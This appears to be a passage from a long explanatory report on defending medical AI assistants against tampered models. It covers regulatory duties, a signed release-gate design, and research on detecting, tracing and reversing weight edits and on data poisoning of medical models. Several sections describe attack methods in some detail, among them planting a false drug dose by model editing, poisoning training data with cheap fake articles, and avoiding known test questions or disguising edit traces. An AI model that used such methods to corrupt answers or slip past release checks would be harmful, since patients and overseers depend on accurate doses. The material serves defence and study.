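where D measures how far the service's answers differ from those of the contracted model and ε is a small tolerance. A provider that secretly switched to a cheaper model would probably violate the condition, as would an intruder who edited the weights in memory.

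But the condition compares the service only with the contracted model, so it doesn't check whether the model's answers are true. If the vendor's model already contained the false 8-gram limit when the hospital approved it, M* is the edited model. Attestation would correctly identify it and D would be zero, but the doctor would still read 8 grams.

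## Testing an authentic update before patients rely on it

Attestation can prove that the model now running is the one the hospital approved. The value of that proof depends on how the hospital approved the model. A signature check authenticates an update but doesn't validate its behavior, so someone also has to test the same file.

Validating an update is harder than authenticating it because it takes judgement. Somebody has to choose the test questions, know the right answers and decide how many errors to tolerate.

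### Changes agreed with the regulator in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is slow for a model that its maker wants to retrain often. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for a set of future changes together with permission for the device. The FDA explained what such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's 2025 edition, dated August, is the current one. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a plan in the current edition still has three parts:

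- The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected effect on performance. It also states whether people or software will install the change and whether every device will get the same one.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

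Developers must not have access to the test data while they retrain the model. They compare the new version with the original device and the last modified version, and check functions that the change was not meant to affect. If the new version misses a pass mark, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The maker may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

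In one question of a long appendix, the FDA also asks makers how they would stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to influence the model. The question concerns the data sets, not the file of weights.

The guidance gives hypothetical examples of what falls outside a plan. One is an intensive-care monitor whose plan lets the maker retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many emergencies. The retrained monitor turns out to predict emergencies before they begin. The maker needs a new submission before claiming this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, the maker of ventilator software makes a planned change but tests it against a different standard of correctness from the one agreed. That change probably needs a new submission too. If a maker departs from the plan, the FDA could seize the product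 or seek a court order against the maker.

Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. A significant change to any of the other 751 still requires a new submission.

### Security updates for connected devices

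American law places further duties on makers of devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA's current guidance is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February. It replaced a 2025 edition without adding technical requirements, according to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026).

Device makers must release fixes for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule that they can justify. For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, they must release a fix as soon as possible, outside that schedule. They must also give the FDA a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities, and a list of the device's software components.

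The FDA recommends that a device authenticate every update before installing it. The FDA adds that "authenticity implies that data is accurate", which is true only if the data were accurate when the sender approved them. An update edited before signing can pass authentication and still contain inaccurate data.

When a maker seeks permission for a modified device, the FDA asks for less security paperwork if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connections as they were. A retrained model could fit that description, and so could a model with a planted fact, since ROME changes only the numbers in one matrix. The FDA says it will still consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but it intends to concentrate on changes to security controls. An update that altered only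 the weights might therefore get a light security review.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulated models more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training), inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The measures must also cover flaws in the model. For systems that keep learning in use, providers must also deal with biased outputs that could feed back into later training.

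Editing a base model before a company fine-tunes it seems to be model poisoning as the Article defines it. Editing the finished weights fits that definition less well, though the general duty to resist tampering should cover it. It is less clear whether an employee with legitimate access counts as an outsider. The Article also doesn't prescribe a test that would find a single false fact.

Most care providers will use systems built on another company's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines this arrangement in hiring. In care, as in hiring, the company that builds the high-risk system is responsible for its compliance, even if it buys the model from elsewhere. It therefore needs technical information that the model's developer may not supply. A start-up that sells a diagnostic assistant could have to explain to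 the regulator how it defends against model poisoning without knowing who had access to the weights during training.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The first group includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency, and the second includes AI in medical devices.

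### Care tools that these rules miss

The FDA's rules apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device. American law excludes software for scheduling, billing and other administration, along with most software that only stores patient records. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis of each recommendation themselves. The rules therefore don't cover an appointment chatbot or, in general, a tool that only drafts a doctor's notes. They also don't cover a general-purpose chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for diagnosis or treatment, even if doctors use it for both.

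The assistant that answers questions about doses could be exempt or not, depending on what its maker claims for it and whether a doctor could check the reasoning behind an answer. The exemption relies on doctors actually checking, but automation bias makes them less likely to. The change-plan guidance is also of little use for generative tools, because none of its six example devices writes text.

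In Europe, the duties for high-risk systems would usually not apply to a tool that drafts case notes for social workers, unless it also assessed people or influenced decisions about them. They would not apply to an ordinary parcel-tracking chatbot either. Organisations that use such tools have to set their own conditions for accepting an update.

### A signed list of conditions for release

One design for such testing appeared in July 2026 in *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026). It describes controls for the whole life of a model, from approval to withdrawal, meant to stop models from helping with serious harm in six areas: cyberattacks, dangerous materials, violence, fraud, disinformation and harassment. False medical advice is not among them, but a hospital could add it.

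Each new version needs a manifest, a signed file that fixes exactly what is up for approval. It contains a hash covering the model, its standing instructions, its tools and the rules for routing requests. It also records the test results and an expiry date. Two approvers, one for security and one for safety, sign it independently. The gate then applies a rule with no room for trade-offs:

release = V ∧ (t < T) ∧ (O = ∅) ∧ A ∧ M ∧ R ∧ S ∧ X ∧ (q ≤ β in every area)

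The symbol ∧ means "and". V means that the signature is valid, t is the current time, and T is the expiry date. O is the list of unresolved problems serious enough to block release, and it must be empty. The next five letters mean that access controls, monitoring, rollback, security review and approval are in place. q is the measured risk in one area, and β is the highest risk allowed there. If any condition fails, the model stays offline, and a good result in one area can't make up for a bad one in another.

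Suppose a hospital adds false doses as a test area, with a limit of 1 per cent. Someone at the vendor planted the 8-gram limit for paracetamol before the update was signed, and by luck one of the hospital's 1,000 test questions asks about it.

| Condition | Result for the edited update |
|---|---|
| Valid signature, not expired | Pass |
| No blocking problems | Pass, unless a tester lists the false dose as one |
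| Access, monitoring, rollback, security, approval | Pass |
| False doses at or below 1 per cent | Pass, at 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent |

The test detected the edit, but the gate would still release the model because a single error is well under the limit. A hospital that adopts this design should block the release of a model that makes any dangerous dose error, even if its average performance is good.

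After release, detectors score each request for risk, and a separate component checks each answer. The system can answer normally, give a limited answer, refuse, or send the case for review. A fifth option, starting an incident process that involves outsiders, needs separate human authorisation. To choose, it estimates the possible harm of each action on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds a margin for its own uncertainty:

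K = (1 − ε) × expected harm + ε × worst possible harm

If a normal answer has an expected harm of 0.01 and a worst case of 1, a margin ε of 5 per cent gives a weighted harm of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595. With a ceiling of 0.05, the system would have to choose a more cautious action, even though the expected harm is well below the ceiling. The system considers convenience, privacy and delay only when choosing among actions under the ceiling. A confident but wrong answer of "8 grams" might never trigger this caution, because the detectors are designed to flag dangerous requests and dangerous help, not wrong facts.

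### The assumptions behind SAGE's proofs

Eslamimehr proves that making any condition worse can't turn a rejected version into an accepted one. Each log entry carries a signature and a hash of the policy in force, and another theorem shows that nobody can substitute a different policy unnoticed without forging a signature or finding two files with the same hash. Eslamimehr also used PRISM, a program that checks models of systems against stated rules, on two simplified versions of the design. In the one that covers releases, every breach led to containment or rollback, and any material change took the model out of service. This simplified version has only eight states, so the result applies to the plan, not to any real server or operator.

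The most useful result for a hospital concerns checks that fail together. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous answers. If their failures are independent, both miss the same answer only 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is up to a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault, such as a corrupted drug list, that disables both. The chance that both miss an answer could then be as high as

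0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0595

or about 6 per cent. A third check of the same quality, exposed to the same fault, would lower this only to about 5.1 per cent. No number of extra checks brings it below 5, so beyond that point the hospital has to remove the shared fault.

The proofs assume that attackers can't forge signatures and that different people hold the signing keys. They don't cover attacks during training or deception of the people who approve releases, so testing at the gate would have to catch an edit made in the vendor's training system.

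### What the SAGE study tested

The experiment sent 84 cases to each of ten commercial model versions: four GPT, four Claude and two Gemini. Most of the cases were harmful requests, some in altered formats, and the rest were harmless or ambiguous. The 840 calls produced 794 responses and 46 errors. Eslamimehr planned to have two other language models judge each response, which required 1,588 judgments. Only 449 succeeded. They covered 375 responses, of which 74 got both judgments. More than half of the 794 responses got none.

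Average harmful compliance ranged from 0 to 0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale among the eight versions with enough judgments to score. The versions differed more in how helpful they were with harmless requests and how well they suggested safe alternatives. No human checked the judgments, and each model answered each case only once.

Eslamimehr doesn't describe any of the ten versions as edited, and the study did not plant false facts or score medical accuracy. It also measured the models without SAGE around them. The signing, review and rollback services exist only as specifications, so the design has not been tested against a targeted edit.

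### One altered fact among 100,000

Any release gate depends on its tests, and a test suite can ask only so many questions. Suppose that 100,000 facts matter to a hospital and its suite checks 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The chance that the suite includes one particular edited fact is

1,000 / 100,000 = 1 per cent

so the update passes unexamined on that point 99 times out of 100. Asking about the fact isn't always enough either, since some edits don't take effect when the question uses different words.

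An attack that alters more facts is easier to find. With 10 altered facts, the chance of checking at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, and with 100 it is about 63 per cent. Unintended changes to related facts also make an edit easier to find. If changing the paracetamol limit also disturbed 20 related facts, the chance of checking at least one of the 21 would be about 19 per cent. The tester would still have to recognise one wrong answer as a sign of tampering rather than an ordinary error.

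Random sampling is also a poor way to choose 1,000 questions when errors in some facts are much more dangerous than errors in others. If the hospital uses 800 medicines, it can ask for the maximum dose of every one and have 200 questions left for other risks. The dose questions would cover the most obvious targets for tampering, though the attacker could instead change a drug interaction or a warning about children.

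### Secret questions, version comparisons and staged release

An insider who has seen a fixed list of questions can choose a fact it doesn't cover, reducing the 1 per cent chance of detection to zero. Keeping the questions secret prevents this but doesn't raise the chance above 1 per cent. Drawing a fresh random sample for each update gives the hospital more chances to check an edit that persists, though it would need 69 updates to have an even chance of doing so. Secrecy also weakens as tests are reused, and the FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from gradually learning what the tests contain.

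Comparing the new version with the previous one avoids the need for 100,000 correct answers. Software can put every question to both versions, with random variation switched off, and list the answers that changed. At one question a second, this would take about 28 hours per version. If legitimate retraining changed 2 per cent of the answers, reviewers would have 2,000 differences to read, and a change from 4 to 8 grams would be among them. At a minute each, this would take about 33 hours, which seems reasonable for a major update to a system that gives doses.

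The comparison would miss an edit that was already in the older version. If an attacker planted the 8 grams in version 2 and nobody noticed, versions 2 and 3 would give the same answer. Comparing version 3 with version 1 would reveal the change, which is a good reason to follow the FDA's advice to test an update against the original version as well as the previous one. But the FDA's advice concerns performance scores, which could hide one changed answer. Neither comparison will reveal a false fact that was there from the start or that appears only after a secret trigger phrase.

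With staged release, the hospital gives the update to a few users first and expands its use if nothing goes wrong. This works well for faults that appear in ordinary conversation, such as the one that followed a parcel firm's chatbot update. It is less likely to catch an error in a fact that users rarely ask about. If an assistant gets 10,000 questions a day, one of them about the maximum dose of paracetamol, and 5 per cent of users have the new version, the new version will get that question about once every 20 days. A two-week trial has roughly an even chance of including the question, and the doctor who asks it still has to notice the error. Staged release does limit how many patients an undetected edit can affect during the trial.

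A hospital that finds a bad update needs a tested way to restore an earlier version. The FDA asks device makers whether they have criteria or a plan for doing this. In SAGE, the software checks the earlier version's hash before restoring it. It then lets running tasks finish, cancels the bad version's access, moves users to the restored version and signs a record of what it did. The software that triggers the rollback can't approve a new release or change the risk limits.

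The previous version may not be safe either. If the edit arrived two updates ago, going back one version won't remove it. An older version may also lack a security fix that came in the same package as the new weights, so the hospital would reopen a vulnerability when it rolled back to correct the dose. Vendors can avoid that by shipping weights and security fixes separately.

Rollback also doesn't correct the wrong doses already entered in patients' charts. To find them, the hospital could rerun doctors' questions from the affected period on the restored version and look for answers that differ. The FDA similarly asks makers whether they will rerun earlier patient data after an update and report clinically meaningful differences. The hospital can rerun the questions only if it has kept them, and SAGE's ordinary logs omit them to protect privacy.

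## Finding and undoing an edit from the weights alone

Rollback works only if somebody has kept a version without the edit. If an attacker planted the 8-gram limit for paracetamol before the vendor signed its first release, there may be no such version, and the hospital can examine only the weights.

A position paper by Youssef and colleagues called for methods that find and reverse edits by analysing the weights, and most of the same researchers then developed some. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that the defender has the edited model but neither the original weights nor any information about the edit. They try to identify the planted answer (tracing) and restore the original one (reversal).

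### Checking one fact at a time

An earlier detector from the same group needed a list of facts to check. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier that labels each fact as edited or unedited. The researchers asked an edited model a reworded question about each fact and recorded the model's last internal vector and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. ROME usually makes a planted answer much more probable than an answer learned in training, and the classifier detects that difference.

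The classifier needed only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts as training examples. For ROME edits, its F1 score, which combines the share of facts it flagged that had been edited with the share of edits it found, reached 98.0 out of 100. For MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes, the score fell as low as 53.6, little better than guessing.

Even a score of 98 leaves a lot of work when only one fact is false. In that test 98.6 per cent of the alarms were right, and the classifier found 97.4 per cent of the edits. If the test contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, as the training set did, the share of unedited facts that it wrongly flagged was

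0.974 × (1 − 0.986) / 0.986 = 0.0138

or about 1.4 per cent. A hospital that checked 100,000 facts would get roughly 1,400 false alarms and one real one. If it checked only the maximum doses of its 800 medicines, it would get about 11 false alarms, which a pharmacist could clear quickly.

The defender also has to guess the editing method. Mao and colleagues trained a similar classifier on GPT2-XL for EditRisk-Bench. It detected ROME and MEMIT edits accurately but did not generalize well to methods missing from its training. Fine-tuning the model mattered less. The 2024 detector, trained on the original GPT2-XL, scored 96.6 on that model and 95 on a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. A hospital with an adapted model could therefore train a detector on the public base model.

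### Making the model name the planted answer

Tracing needs no list of facts. Normally a model's weights stay the same while the questions change. Youssef and colleagues kept the question the same and changed one weight matrix. Their question was five invented tokens with random vectors, so it had no meaning. The training went like this:

1. Use ROME to plant a false fact, then save the edited matrix and the planted answer. Do this for 600 facts, one edit at a time.
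2. Put one of the saved matrices into the model and feed in the five tokens.
3. Adjust the other weights in one layer so that the planted answer becomes more probable. Leave the edited matrix alone.
4. Repeat with the other matrices, up to 100 times each.
5. Insert a matrix that was not in the training set and read the model's answer.

The 600 edits covered 20 relations, such as a person's employer or a company's headquarters. On 300 new edits from those relations, the four models named the planted answer 88.5 to 99.7 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the version of ROME. On 330 edits from 11 relations left out of training, they named it at least 85 per cent of the time. GPT2-XL did best and Qwen2.5-7B worst. Youssef and colleagues think tracing works because ROME promotes the planted answer so strongly that the model can produce it without the original question.

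For the paracetamol edit, a perfect trace would give "8 grams" but not the drug. A separate classifier predicted the relation from the edited matrix. It was right 92 to 99 per cent of the time with two possible relations, but with 30 its accuracy fell to 65 per cent for GPT2-XL and 27 per cent for Llama 3, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. An edited dose might be easier to track down, because a pharmacist could ask the model about every medicine and look for the answer "8 grams", though none of the relations in these tests involved a dose.

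The training also required a clean model, which Youssef and colleagues edited to make their 600 matrices. This hospital has no clean model, so it would have to make its practice edits on the suspect copy. Every training matrix would then contain the hidden edit as well as the practice edit. The researchers did not test this.

A clean copy of the model makes the search much easier. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, subtracted the original matrix from the edited one, which leaves only the update. The update's rank shows how many facts changed, and its directions can be used to identify their subjects. On Llama 3, they recovered more than 99 per cent of the edited subjects from a list of candidates that included them. They presented this as a privacy threat, since developers also use editing to remove personal data. An investigator who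 later obtained a clean copy could use the same subtraction to learn which drug the model had been getting wrong, and so which patients' charts to check.

### Why a rank-one edit stands out

Reversal starts with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term, or component, responds to one input direction v and produces one output direction u. Its singular value σ is its strength, and the components are listed from strongest to weakest. A ROME update has the same form as a single component, so a strong update should appear near the start of the list.

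A new toy example shows how. Let the original matrix have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives two components of strength 1. The key for paracetamol is (1, 3), and the matrix returns (1, 3), meaning "4 grams". The attacker wants (11, 3), meaning "8 grams". ROME's formula favours input directions that ordinary keys seldom use. If that is the first direction here, the update adds 10 to the top-left number, and the edited matrix has

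rows (11, 0) and (0, 1)

Its components have strengths 11 and 1. Dropping the stronger one leaves rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

| Key | Original output | Edited output | Output after dropping the strongest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (11, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Drug that uses only the second direction (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Drug that uses only the first direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (11, 0) | (0, 0) |

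For paracetamol, (0, 3) isn't quite the original output, but it is much closer to "4 grams" than to "8 grams". The repair also erases everything the matrix held about the last drug, because all of it was in the removed component.

The method also works only if the edit is stronger than the model's ordinary components. If the second direction had started with a strength of 20, dropping the strongest component would have removed ordinary knowledge and left the edit in place.

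### Recovery in four models

Youssef and colleagues tried to undo 310 ROME edits in each model by dropping up to 15 components from the edited matrix. They counted an answer as recovered if the resulting model's next token matched the original model's.

| Model | Recovered after dropping one component (%) | Best recovery (%) | Components dropped for best recovery | Planted answer still given (%) |
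|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 |

In GPT2-XL, the strongest component had a similarity of 0.98 out of 1 to ROME's update. In Llama 3, the similarity was 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components, so removing one did little to undo it. In Qwen2.5, about a quarter of the edits still worked at the best setting for undoing them.

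The researchers could pick the best setting because they knew the original answers, which a hospital would not know. For Llama 3 the exact setting hardly matters, since dropping anywhere from 10 to 15 components recovered 77 to 80 per cent of those answers.

Removing a false answer doesn't always restore the old one. At the best setting for Llama 3, the model gave neither the planted nor the original token in about 14 per cent of cases. If the answer is a dose, a third number could be as dangerous as the planted one.

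Checking only the next token also overstates how well the repair worked. In one case with another editing method, AlphaEdit, the original Llama 3 continued "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 70", while the repaired model wrote "the age of 88". This counts as a recovery because both continuations start with "the". An answer about a drug could pass in the same way if it correctly began "up to" but then gave the wrong dose.

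### Other editing methods and larger attacks

Youssef and colleagues also tested MEND, MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit, which all change several matrices for each edit. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge does not use. The last column shows how many components the researchers dropped from each edited matrix, out of the maximum possible.

| Method and model | Planted answer named (%) | Best recovery (%) | Components dropped |
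|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 74.4 | 1 of 1,600 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7 | 71.0 | 1 of 4,096 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 74.8 | 54 of 4,096 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 54.9 | 33 of 3,584 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1.9 | 81 | 475 of 1,600 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 64 | 2,162 of 4,096 |

Tracing almost completely failed on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit promotes the planted answer less strongly, so there is less to find. On Llama 3, the best recovery required discarding more than half of the components.

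A defender who doesn't know the editing method can't tell how many components to drop, and a wrong guess can damage the model. After MEND edits to GPT-J, dropping one component recovered 71 per cent of the original answers, but dropping two recovered only 11 per cent. Both removed almost all the planted answers, so the second component must have held something the model needed.

Planting many facts at once made MEMIT edits harder to undo. After 1,000 simultaneous edits, the best recovery was 67 per cent for Mistral and 47 per cent for Qwen2.5. AlphaEdit results barely changed.

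Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic about reversal, writing that edits to the weights are difficult to revert without the original model. However, they tested reversal only on false facts supplied in the prompt, where recovery was partial and unstable. The results for ROME on GPT2-XL contradict their claim, but it is closer to the truth for MEMIT on Qwen2.5, where nearly half of the original answers were never recovered.

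None of the attackers in these reversal tests tried to hide their edits. Sun and colleagues show that an editor can disguise the trace their own analysis relies on without breaking the edit, so a defence that works against standard ROME may fail against someone who has studied the defence.

### Deciding whether anyone has edited the model

The hospital needs a reason to suspect an edit before it repairs anything. Youssef and colleagues found one sign of an edit, but it worked only in the older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In those models, a ROME update pushes more than 80 per cent of the matrix's rows in the same direction, which makes the rows much more alike. In Llama 3, about half the rows move in each direction, and the effect cancels out.

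Their more general sign of an edit also uses the components. They dropped from 0 to 15 components in turn, had the model continue 100 random Wikipedia passages each time, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84.

The gap could be useful because the passages have nothing to do with the planted fact. But Youssef and colleagues give no cut-off or false-alarm rate, and without the original matrix a hospital would have no baseline for its own model. They also knew which matrix they had edited, whereas a hospital would have to test all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, and each test could raise a false alarm.

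In the reversal tests, recovery was best in the smallest model, GPT2-XL, so it may be worse in much larger models.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix, where a one keeps the weight in that position and a zero deletes it. They adjusted the mask to make the original answers more probable than the planted ones, while deleting few weights and keeping the model's other output close to the original.

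Holmov and colleagues then applied the mask to 1,700 edits it had not been trained on. It made the original answer more probable than the planted one in 82 per cent of cases for GPT-2 XL, 79 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Masks for MEMIT did so in 70 to 78 per cent of cases. They report a success rate of over 70 per cent on unseen edits, which is true of most of their results but not of ROME on Qwen2.5. On ten relations absent from training, the ROME masks reversed 77 per cent of edits for GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent for Llama 3.2.

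They propose that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in the model. In their account, the edited matrix produces an unusually strong signal, and attention in later layers concentrates on it, which suppresses the original answer. That would explain how a repair can restore "4 grams" without being given the correct dose. It may also explain why edited models' other answers so seldom reflect what a planted fact implies.

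The mask can also hinder new edits, and it cut ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 per cent. Holmov and colleagues suggest using it to lock models, but they tested it only against ROME, and more than a third of those edits still succeeded.

Training a mask requires the clean model, the original answers and, for ROME, about 40 hours of processor time. The hospital in this scenario could not train one, but the developer of the base model could, and might publish it. Nobody has tested whether the mask would still work after a hospital had fine-tuned the model.

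### What the repair costs a medical model

Deleting part of a matrix can harm answers that were correct, as the mask did in Llama 3.2. A ROME edit raised that model's perplexity (lower is better) from 9.46 to 9.59, and the mask raised it further to 10.14, so the repair damaged general text prediction about four times as much as the edit had. But in GPT-2 XL, edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7.

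Youssef and colleagues removed 15 components from ROME-edited versions of Llama 3, then ran six standard tests, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The repaired models scored about as well as the edited ones.

This is encouraging, but it isn't enough evidence for a hospital. The tests compared the repaired models with the edited ones, not the original, and gave no separate result for medicine. If a broad exam doesn't detect a single planted dose, it won't detect the loss of a single correct one either. The 15 components removed are 0.4 per cent of the 4,096, but they are the strongest, and each may hold information about several facts. The six tests also covered only ROME edits, so they don't show how much of a model's ability remains after more than half of its components are removed to undo an AlphaEdit edit.

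Some edits are worth keeping. A vendor might have used the same technique to update a dose when a guideline changed, and a general repair doesn't distinguish that update from an attack. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one test on GPT2-XL, removing the strongest components left only 21 per cent of the other edits giving the same output. The paper's own method, which shrinks only the parts of those components that matter for chosen facts, preserved 74 per cent.

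To use this method, the hospital must already know which facts are false, and with that knowledge it could also edit the correct dose back in. A comparison method that Jiang and colleagues call re-editing preserved 85 per cent of the other edits in the same test.

Using the repaired model as a search tool may be safer. The hospital could put its 800 dose questions to the suspect model and to a copy with 15 components removed, then have a pharmacist check every answer that differs. In Llama 3, this removal eliminated about 94 per cent of ROME's planted answers, so a false dose would probably be among those answers, along with some correct doses that the removal had changed. No patient would depend on the damaged copy, and the hospital would not need an earlier version. Nobody has tried this on a medical model. To catch an AlphaEdit edit, the hospital would have to remove far more components,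 which could make the list of changed answers too long to be useful.

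## Screening medical answers against a knowledge graph

To find an edit in a model's weights, a hospital has to guess how the attacker made it, but it can check the model's answers without that guess. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues corrupted models through their training data, then built a check that screened the models' answers against a knowledge graph.

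### Two thousand fake articles

The researchers poisoned copies of The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. TechSpot reports that they chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They generated the false articles with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, after telling it in a prompt that the articles would help research against misinformation. An article might claim that an operation doesn't work for the condition it normally treats, or play down a drug's side effects. A batch of 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100.

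Alber and colleagues then trained their own models from scratch. One clean model and six poisoned ones each had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens. In the poisoned versions, fake articles supplied 0.5 or 1 per cent of the tokens. The researchers tested much smaller amounts of fake text on models with 4 billion parameters, trained on 104.7 billion tokens. They judged harm by reading hundreds of passages that the models generated from openings such as a drug's name followed by "risks".

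The smallest amount of poisoned data that made a significant difference was 0.001 per cent. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, which took 2,000 articles and cost $5, led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". That could mean a rise of 4.8 percentage points or a relative rise of 4.8 per cent. TechSpot puts harmful answers at just over 7 per cent for this amount of poison, so the clean model's rate would have been about 2 per cent if the rise was in percentage points and nearly 7 per cent if it was relative.

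The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, including questions from licensing exams. Broad tests like these therefore fail to detect data poisoning, just as they fail to detect a targeted edit.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and still cost under $100. NYU Langone, the New York hospital group behind the research, writes as if the team had poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the supplement describes only the small models. The estimate assumes that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites a paper by Souly, Rando and colleagues whose title states that attacks need a near-constant number of samples. If that is right, poisoning a large model might take far fewer than 40,000 articles.

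Three common remedies didn't significantly reduce the harm. The researchers told a poisoned model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it a relevant PubMed abstract, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of the models had been trained to follow instructions or use supplied text, so the first two remedies were unlikely to work.

### From a sentence to a triple

The screen works on the finished answer:

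1. GPT-4 lists the answer's medical claims as triples, each with an origin, a relationship and a target. Its instructions tell it to leave out claims that are too vague.
2. An encoder trained on PubMed searches turns each part into a vector and finds the closest concepts and relationships in the graph.
3. If one of the matches is exact, the software discards the approximate ones.
4. The software looks up the resulting triple in the graph.
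5. If the claim contains a negation, such as "does not treat", the software reverses the result.
6. The screen flags an answer containing a claim that fails.

The graph is a reduced version of BIOS, which was compiled by software from PubMed papers. Alber and colleagues removed the synonyms and kept 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples, relying on the encoder to match different names for the same concept.

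Han and colleagues edited falsehoods into models, including the claim that insulin treats low blood sugar. Suppose the graph contains the true claim, that insulin treats high blood sugar, but not the false one.

| Step | "Insulin is given for high blood sugar" | "Insulin is given for low blood sugar" |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted triple | insulin, given for, high blood sugar | insulin, given for, low blood sugar |
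| Closest terms in the graph | insulin, may treat, hyperglycaemia | insulin, may treat, hypoglycaemia |
| Triple in the graph | Yes | No |
| Result | Passes | Flagged |

The relationship has to match as well as the two concepts. Insulin can cause low blood sugar, so a medical graph may well link the two as drug and side effect, and a screen that checked only for a connection would pass the false sentence. Step 3 guards against a different mistake, where the encoder treats two similar terms as interchangeable. Adding it raised the share of false triples caught from 74.0 to 81.2 per cent, but it also caused more false alarms.

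Negated statements need their own step because the graph mostly records what is true. In an example from the supplement, the encoder matches "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to the triple "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke". That triple isn't in the graph, so the lookup fails, and reversing the result correctly accepts the statement. But if the graph is missing a treatment that works, this step will also accept an answer that wrongly denies that it works.

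NYU Langone describes the screen as close to real time, independent of the model it checks and able to run on consumer hardware. But the tested version sent every answer to GPT-4 for step 1. A hospital that can't send patient data outside its own systems would need an extractor it could run itself.

### From 91.9 per cent to 5,600 false alarms

The screen caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give its precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, as 81.3 per cent. That would make the F1 score 86.3. The supplement gives 80.3 per cent, which does produce 85.7:

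2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

The 81.3 per cent probably comes from another line in the same table, which gives the share of individual false triples that the screen caught.

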